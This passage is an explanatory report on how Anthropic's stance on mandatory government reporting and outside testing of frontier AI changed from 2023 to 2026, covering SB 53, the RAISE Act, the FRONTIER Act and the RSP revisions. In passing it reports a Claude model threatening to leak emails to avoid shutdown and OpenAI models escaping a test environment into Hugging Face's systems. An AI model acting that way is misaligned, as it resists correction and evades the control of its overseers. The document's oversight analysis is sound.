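# Anthropic's public positions on mandatory government reporting of frontier AI safety testing

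## What a law on AI safety testing can require, and what US law requires now

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude models. It is one of a few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. Before releasing a frontier model, these companies test whether it could help cause a catastrophe. As of December 2026, federal law does not require them to report the results to the government. California requires the largest developers to publish a good deal about their tests and to send a smaller amount of information to a state office. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued for years that the law should require more, though the requirements they favor have changed.

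A safety test in this sense evaluates whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic described one such test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards switched off. Graders scored the plans, and those written with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on average as those written with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and it released the model under stricter protections than any earlier Claude. That conclusion depended on Anthropic's judgment as well as the scores, because Anthropic chose the task and the threshold and interpreted the result. It is therefore important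 who else gets to see the result.

A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's general written policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Anthropic has two safety frameworks. The first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from 2023 and is voluntary. Anthropic published the second, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to satisfy California's new law. It said then that the RSP might go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them, and would stay voluntary, so Anthropic can still withdraw any promise that appears only in the RSP.

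### Four duties

People use "transparency" and "mandatory reporting" for arrangements that have quite different effects. A law can require a developer to publish its test results, to file them with a government body, perhaps in confidence, or to let outsiders test its models. It can also authorize an official to block a model's release.

In a hypothetical case, a company's biologists find, two weeks before the release of a model called Lantern, that novices using it do three times as well on a weapons-planning task as novices without it. The company already has a safety framework on its website. On release day it adds a long system card that reports the threefold figure but omits details of the task that would help an attacker. The company has published these documents but filed nothing with the government, so an official who wants the figure has to get it from the same document as everyone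 else, on the same day and with the same omissions. Nobody outside the company has tested Lantern, so the figure has not been independently checked. The Secretary of Commerce could ask the company for a delay but could not order one.

A company could also give an agency every test result confidentially and publish none of them. The government would then know about Lantern, but the scientists best placed to find a flaw in the test would not. Secrecy is useful for biological tests because a full account may include instructions that someone could misuse, but it also prevents outside criticism.

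A filing duty can also cover test results, which concern what a model could do, or critical safety incidents, which have already happened, or both. Examples of incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and harm from a loss of control. If a law requires prompt reports of incidents but not test results, Lantern's developer would not have to report anything to the government until an incident occurred.

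### The rules from 2023 to 2026

The first arrangement was a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made to the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. These commitments addressed three of the four duties and set no penalty for a company that broke them.

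On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies developing models above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the federal government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. In these tests, people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. The public had no right to see the test results, and the order gave no official the power to hold back a release.

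The duty to report to the government lasted about fifteen months. It rested on a presidential order, so the next president could end it with just a signature. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it by then.

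State legislatures then passed bills on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, and to send a state emergency office incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois legislators passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal activity of June 2026 that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts all three as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass.

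On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up his administration's first process for examining models before release, although its opening lines state that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to Ropes & Gray, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, were to design a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Agencies had until 1 August to design this framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity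 and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Ropes & Gray expect that a voluntary scheme with enough members will become a standard that companies would find risky to ignore. That may well happen, but the pressure would be commercial and reputational, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. The scheme is also narrow, because its classified tests measure cyber capabilities. Lantern's biology result would therefore not bring it within the order.

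### The FRONTIER Act

One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would impose all four duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft's best-known proposal was to have federal law displace, or preempt, state laws for three years, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

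The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the Biden order, and its demands grow with the size of the developer:

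- Any developer of such a model would publish a report by the day of release, including each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. It would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework. Every three months, unless it agreed another schedule with the department, it would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models.
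- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would in addition hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce. That organisation would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer simultaneously.

Regardless of these size classes, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation of the reporting duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continues.

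Even this bill would not generally require a developer to report a test result to the federal government as soon as it had one. Lantern's threefold figure would become public by release day, and if the company redacted the details of the task, it would have to give Commerce an unredacted copy. The department could learn of the danger earlier in two ways. If the company was large and already using Lantern in its own work, a quarterly summary should mention the risk. If it was very large, the verification organisation could see the result and report it. A smaller company that did not use Lantern before release could meet its duties without telling anyone beforehand.

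The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows its last action as referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17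 September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's statements by date

- **21 July 2023:** Anthropic joins the White House voluntary commitments.
- **25 July 2023:** Amodei tells a Senate subcommittee that powerful new models need a testing and auditing regime.
- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
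- **25 March 2024:** Anthropic publishes an essay calling third-party testing a key ingredient of AI policy.
- **23 July 2024:** Anthropic writes to a California legislator that it would support SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, if amended.
- **21 August 2024:** Amodei writes to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweigh its costs.
- **31 October 2024:** Anthropic urges governments to pass targeted AI regulation within eighteen months.
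- **6 March 2025:** Anthropic asks the White House to build up the government's own capacity to test models for national security risks.
- **5 June 2025:** Amodei, in *The New York Times*, opposes a ten-year ban on state AI laws and calls for a federal transparency standard.
- **7 July 2025:** Anthropic proposes a transparency framework for federal legislation.
- **8 September 2025:** Anthropic endorses SB 53.
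- **December 2025:** Anthropic publishes its compliance framework for SB 53 and repeats its call for a federal standard.
- **Early 2026:** Anthropic supports SB 315 in Illinois.
- **June 2026:** Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic releases a legislative proposal for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models.
- **Late November and early December 2026:** Amodei makes further public statements on regulation.

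## Why Anthropic wanted disclosure required by law

From October 2024 until the end of 2025, Anthropic mainly asked lawmakers to make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, and to punish them for lying about either. Its reasons were that outsiders could not check whether a company followed its own safety policy, that competition might push companies to stop disclosing voluntarily, and that the science of testing was too young for a law to prescribe the tests.

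### The argument

In October 2024, after a year of working under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic conceded in its post *The case for targeted regulation* that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify any AI company's adherence to its RSP" or the results of tests under it. Anthropic's RSP requires the company to apply stronger safety and security measures when a model reaches a defined level of capability. Outsiders could read the policy but could not find out whether a model had reached that level or whether Anthropic had then applied those measures.

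According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei wrote in a June 2025 *New York Times* essay that, in an internal test, Anthropic's latest model had threatened to reveal private emails if a plan to shut it down went ahead. He compared such tests to wind tunnel trials, which find an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety policies, but no federal law required them to. He wanted Congress to require developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, their steps to reduce risk and their criteria for release.

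Anthropic (2025) made the point about competition most clearly in its endorsement of SB 53, writing that without the bill, competition might give developers "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that publishes an alarming test result worries critics and customers, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids the trouble. If both must publish, the rival loses that advantage. This was a forecast, and the endorsement named no company that had already cut back.

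Anthropic's third reason, which limited what it was asking for, was that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do harm. It gave this reason in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, the July 2025 post that introduced its proposal for legislation. Amodei had the same worry about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told KQED in September 2025 that "having to comply with all these precise tests would be too rigid".

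In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then, he argued, could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Disclosure would build up evidence in the meantime, which legislators could later use to write narrower and better rules. On this account, disclosure was always a first stage, so the company's 2026 request for compulsory testing is less of a reversal than it might look.

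In the October 2024 post, Anthropic also explained why a law should cover models instead of particular uses of them. The same chatbot can summarize a document or help plan an attack, so a regulator would struggle to list the uses in advance. But a frontier model needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes its developer fairly easy to identify. Anthropic wanted governments to act within eighteen months, citing how fast models were improving. On one test of real software problems, the best score had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. By the end of the eighteen months, in April 2026, California and New York had passed laws, but Congress had not.

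### The problem of weak policies

In the October post, Anthropic said that good regulation needed transparency, incentives for better safety practice, and simplicity. It included incentives because it thought that under a law requiring only transparency, "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices."

Suppose the developer of Lantern, the hypothetical model that tripled novices' scores on a weapons-planning task, has a safety framework that promises only to tell users not to build weapons. If the developer publishes the framework, keeps that promise and accurately reports the tripled scores, it will have disclosed everything but barely reduced the danger.

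Anthropic suggested several remedies. Regulators could name the threats that every safety framework must address and require a reasonable response, leaving the details to companies. They could set standards for the frameworks themselves. Or they could compare companies' frameworks and hold to account any developer that fell obviously below industry best practice. Anthropic said it was unsure which would work best. It was firmer that the rules should be simple, because it feared that voters and politicians would come to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical regulation.

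Anthropic also asked in the post for "some mechanism to verify the accuracy" of what companies published. The bill outline it released nine months later, in July 2025, included neither that mechanism nor any of the remedies for weak frameworks. The outline relied on companies to certify their own compliance, and on public opinion to punish a framework that was honest but weak. Anthropic presented it as an interim step while governments, companies and academics worked out agreed standards, a process it thought could take months or years. Even so, the proposal was weaker than Anthropic's own account of the problem called for.

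### The July 2025 framework and SB 53

Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would cover companies that build frontier models and pass some combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It gives no figures for these thresholds, but the accompanying post listed $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, as examples Anthropic had discussed internally.

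Each covered company would have to write a "secure development framework", Anthropic's term here for a safety framework, explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The outline limits these to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to serious harm from models acting against the intentions of their developers and users. The definition excludes a person using a model to hack a bank, which looks odd now because Amodei, in his 2026 essay, treats cyberattacks as the risk that proved the need for stronger law. The company would also have to name an officer responsible for the framework, say how it may change the framework, and keep old versions for at least five years.

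The company would publish the framework on a public website. When it released a new model, or gave an existing one a substantial new capability, it would also publish a system card summarizing its tests, the results and the safeguards required. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, but it would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction.

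The outline would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance with the framework. This clause would also provide most of the protection for whistleblowers. Existing law protects employees who report certain legal violations, so making false safety claims illegal would extend that protection to employees who expose them. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to correct them.

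California's law follows the same general plan and adds to it. The right-hand column below summarizes the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The largest, with thresholds left open | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
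| Public documents | Safety framework, system cards, statement of compliance | Safety framework, plus a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Sent to the state, not to the public | Nothing | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, business information, public safety, model security | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |
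| Whistleblowers | Internal reporting process; existing protections apply to reports of false statements | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; large developers must run an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalties | Civil penalties of no stated size, after 30 days to correct | Up to $1 million per violation, with no correction period |

The reports to the state are the largest difference. They go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must write an annual report on incidents with the companies' names removed. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt. The developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent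 risk of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53 a large developer would have to publish a summary of Lantern's threefold result by release day. The state would learn of it sooner only if the company had assessed the risks of using Lantern internally and a quarterly summary came due before then. The law also does not solve the problem of weak policies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards, and developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

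Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but it wanted more than the bill provided. Above all, it wanted a federal law. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules themselves, whereas SB 53 only has a state department recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. Anthropic worried that the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some powerful models. The framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

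### A test of the claim about competition

Anthropic had predicted that competition would wear down voluntary commitments. In February 2026 it changed its own.

Earlier versions of the RSP committed Anthropic to pause developing and releasing a model if it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped this commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report the company's main reason, that if it slowed down and its competitors did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. A security standard meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights had been a commitment for future, more capable models. In version 3.0, Anthropic made it a recommendation to the whole industry. Existing protections stayed in place.

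Meanwhile, Anthropic's disclosures increased. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months that assesses the combined danger from its public models and some of its internal-only models, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. The policy also introduced a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the rewritten policy at first but warmed to it, largely because of these additions. They still complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

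In 2025 Anthropic warned that companies would disclose less under pressure. The episode supports a different claim, because Anthropic gave up a promise to stop and disclosed more. The evidence that competition was the cause is mostly the company's own word. But if one accepts its explanation, a developer that had argued for years that such policies were practical decided it could not keep the most demanding part of its own. That is a fairly strong argument for legal limits on what companies may do, and a weaker one for a law that only requires them to publish.

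SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It allows a developer to weaken its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both its new policy and its reasons. In its December 2025 post on complying with the law, Anthropic had said that SB 53 ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", which is accurate, though a company can still abandon them publicly.

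The rewrite also counts against Anthropic. The old policy contained an escape clause that let the company lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones, but many readers thought it had firmly promised to pause, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Before the rewrite, Amodei had told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that "our commitments have held up pretty well". Anyone who relied on that has reason to discount the company's remaining voluntary promises. Weaker legal requirements would be a strange response, though. Williams and Freund argued that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic proposed compulsory testing less than four months later.

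### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening legislators into passing rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

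A post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had prompted the attack, which he called "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had no interest in hurting startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

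For startups, the exemption is a good answer, although Amodei slightly overstated it. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish basic facts about it, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, and very few startups could pay for a training run of that size.

The charge would be stronger if it concerned Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other developers already did. Such a law requires little new work from Anthropic and more from a large competitor that has never published much. This gives Anthropic a real but modest commercial advantage, which the competitor can remove by writing the same kinds of document. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish, but the effects of a disclosure law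 are easier to judge, and SB 53 does little to keep anyone out of the market.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks had continued his criticism, complaining that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei again pointed to the exemptions for less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, but did not think this meant only a handful of companies would survive. Compulsory testing would cost far more than publishing a document, so the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against Anthropic's 2026 proposal than against anything it asked for in 2025.

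Other opponents think regulation of any kind is premature. In Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini's *Steven Sinofsky* (2026), a July conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks. In 2025, Anthropic shared only the first view. It thought governments knew too little to write detailed rules, and it wanted disclosure so that they could learn. Sinofsky's objection is therefore stronger against rules on how developers build or test models than against a duty to publish what they found.

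### New York's RAISE Act

Critics who want stronger laws accuse Anthropic of inconsistency. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and Clark criticized it. A year later Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped pass.

Clark thought state bills should stick to transparency, and the bill he criticized went further. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone* (2025) explains that it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports Clark's view that some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". He also thought the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and feared multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations and enforcement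 before a company had a chance to correct a mistake.

Alex Bores, the assembly member who co-wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, not to small businesses. He also said that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the initial report could be short. He argued that a right to correct violations before any penalty would leave the law with almost no force. A few weeks later, Anthropic included such a right in its own proposal.

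Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with the wording of California's law, and legislators negotiated to restore some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed amendments in January. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the amendments considerably weakened the act. According to IAPP, the final version covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when Hochul signed the bill, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

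Clark's and Amodei's statements mostly don't contradict each other, because Clark objected to the original bill and Amodei took credit for a rather different law, modelled on one that Anthropic had already endorsed. The law did keep some of what Clark disliked. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that developers still have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic evidently decided it could accept both. Still, unless Anthropic did more in private in the months between, "helping to pass" is a generous description of its role, since it criticized the bill when the legislature passed it and welcomed it only after the governor had negotiated it down.

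## Outside testing and reports to government

Anthropic first asked for mandatory outside testing in 2023, three years before it released its Advanced AI Framework. By early 2025, it wanted the law to require testing only if evidence of serious danger emerged.

### From 2023 to March 2025

In June 2023, Anthropic (2023) answered a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic wanted the law to require red teaming by outsiders before an advanced model could be released. It also wanted the government to help increase the number of outside testers first, because almost everyone with the skills worked at AI companies.

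Anthropic's summary of the reply, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, proposes requiring companies to disclose their test methods and results, though not always publicly. Before a large training run, a developer would confidentially register the model's specifications and safety plans with its national government. If the finished model exceeded an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would halt the release and notify regulators.

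Seven weeks later Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon. They found that current systems could supply some of these steps, though unreliably, and Amodei expected that systems might supply all of them within two or three years. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) therefore recommended a "testing and auditing regime" like those for cars and airplanes. New models would have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. He also warned that the science of testing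 was at a very early stage and needed public funding.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (spring 2024) argues that tests under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy were not enough, because they depended on decisions by a single private company. The post describes a two-stage testing regime. Every frontier model would first go through a fast automated test, tuned to raise false alarms rather than miss a danger. Flagged models would then get a slower examination, probably led by human experts. Governments might run the national security tests themselves, since some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

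Anthropic expected that the law would "ultimately" require some form of third-party testing before wide release, but it wanted companies to do practice runs first and lawmakers to mandate only a small set of tests. It warned that an easy test that measured safety badly would achieve nothing, and that an accurate test that was hard to run would favor rich companies. The second danger is close to the charge of regulatory capture that David Sacks later made against Anthropic.

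In March 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting advice for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. But the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence, and all four of Anthropic's specific recommendations on testing concerned this capacity:

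- Keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had voluntary agreements with AI companies, and build on those agreements.
- Have NIST develop national security tests in partnership with developers.
- Give government testers access to classified computing.
- Hire a team with both security and AI expertise.

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for government capacity and left for later a legal duty on developers to test. It did not propose requiring that outsiders run the tests or that developers report the results to the government.

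Anthropic reported some early evidence in the same submission, describing "concerning improvements" in its newest model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic did not specify how much more evidence would justify a requirement. When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and it named transparency standards and strict export controls as the crucial next steps.

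### Why Amodei said disclosure was no longer enough

Amodei's main evidence in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic. An attacker with the same ability could threaten banks, power grids and hospitals. Amodei thought biological risks might come soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

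He argued that because one of the dangers was now concrete, lawmakers could write rules aimed at it. He proposed putting frontier models through technical tests and audits, following the Federal Aviation Administration's approach to aircraft.

Mythos Preview is strong evidence that a model can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for outside testing, since Anthropic reported the model's abilities itself. It also directly concerns only one of the four risks that Anthropic wants tests to cover. The case for outside testing rests more on Anthropic's older point that the public should not have to rely on each company's private judgment.

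Amodei's history of Anthropic's position is only partly accurate. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company concluded that "the right approach at that time was transparency". That describes its position from October 2024 quite well, and his point about immature tests appears in both the 2023 testimony and the March 2024 post. But in 2023 he had asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release, using the same comparison with cars and airplanes. The June 2026 proposal therefore returns to much of what he asked for in 2023.

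A footnote to the essay suggests why he changed his mind. Under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that requirements written in advance could take up most of its compliance work while mattering very little, and could miss some of the biggest risks. The policy dates from September 2023, two months after the testimony, so the timing is consistent with this explanation. The essay does not mention that he had once asked for more.

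### The June 2026 framework, step by step

**Coverage.** The Advanced AI Framework would apply only to large developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and a government agency would review the thresholds at least once a year. Anthropic thinks dangerous models may become cheaper to train. If they do, a threshold based on what a model can do might work better than one based on computing power. Until the thresholds change, a small company with a dangerous model would fall outside the rules.

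Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Anthropic's 2025 outline also listed chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but left out cyberattacks.

A developer would publish a system card when it released a model for general access that was materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four areas, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The card would summarize the tests and their results. A model available only to selected customers would not need one.

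At least every six months, the developer would publish a risk report assessing the danger that remained after its safeguards. The report would cover every model it offered to customers, plus any substantially riskier model it used internally. Anthropic says a reader of the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had all the developer's information.

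**Incident reports.** The developer would have to tell the agency about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or of discovering facts that gave reasonable grounds to believe one had occurred. California has the same deadline, while New York's law and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. Anthropic's definition usefully includes the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California's does not. But the framework lacks California's 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

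Each year, the developer would certify to the agency that it had followed its safety framework, and it would face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the most capable models, and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the risk report, stating whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. It could not reveal confidential information, such as trade secrets or a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish criticism freely.

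A developer that picks its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. Both measures are optional for lawmakers, so a law could follow the framework's main requirements and still let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

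Amodei's essay and the framework also differ on who does the testing. The essay calls for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". Under the framework, the developer runs the required tests, and the evaluator examines the models and the developer's reasoning. The framework does not require the evaluator to finish before a release.

The 2026 framework also does not require a developer to send its test results to the government. The agency would receive incident reports, the yearly certificate and some information about security. It would learn about tests from the published documents, and the framework does not expressly entitle it to the unredacted versions that evaluators would see. Anthropic's first proposal, in 2023, went further on this narrow point because it would have had a developer notify regulators when a model exceeded the risk threshold without adequate safeguards.

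### A dangerous test result under both sets of rules

Lantern, the hypothetical model that tripled novices' scores on a weapons-planning task, shows how the two sets of rules would work. Suppose its developer is large enough for both to apply and published its last risk report on 1 February.

| Date | Event | Under SB 53 | Under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Tests show the threefold result | Nothing due at once; if the company uses Lantern internally, its next quarterly summary to the state should cover the risk | Nothing due at once |
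| 15 March | The company releases Lantern | It publishes a summary of its risk assessment and the results | It publishes a system card with its test methods and results |
| 10 June | The company discovers that thieves have copied Lantern's weights, though nobody has been hurt | No incident report due | Report to the federal agency by 25 June |
| 1 August | Six months have passed since the last risk report | No public risk report of this kind due | It publishes a new risk report, which an independent evaluator then reviews |

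Neither set of rules would require the company to tell an official on 1 March that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. An alarming test result is not an incident, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. The framework would add a public review by an outside evaluator, but in this example it would come at least four and a half months after the release.

If the company used Lantern only for its own research, California would still receive the summary, but the public might learn nothing. The framework would require the August risk report to cover Lantern if the model was substantially riskier than the company's public models.

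### Evaluators inside the company

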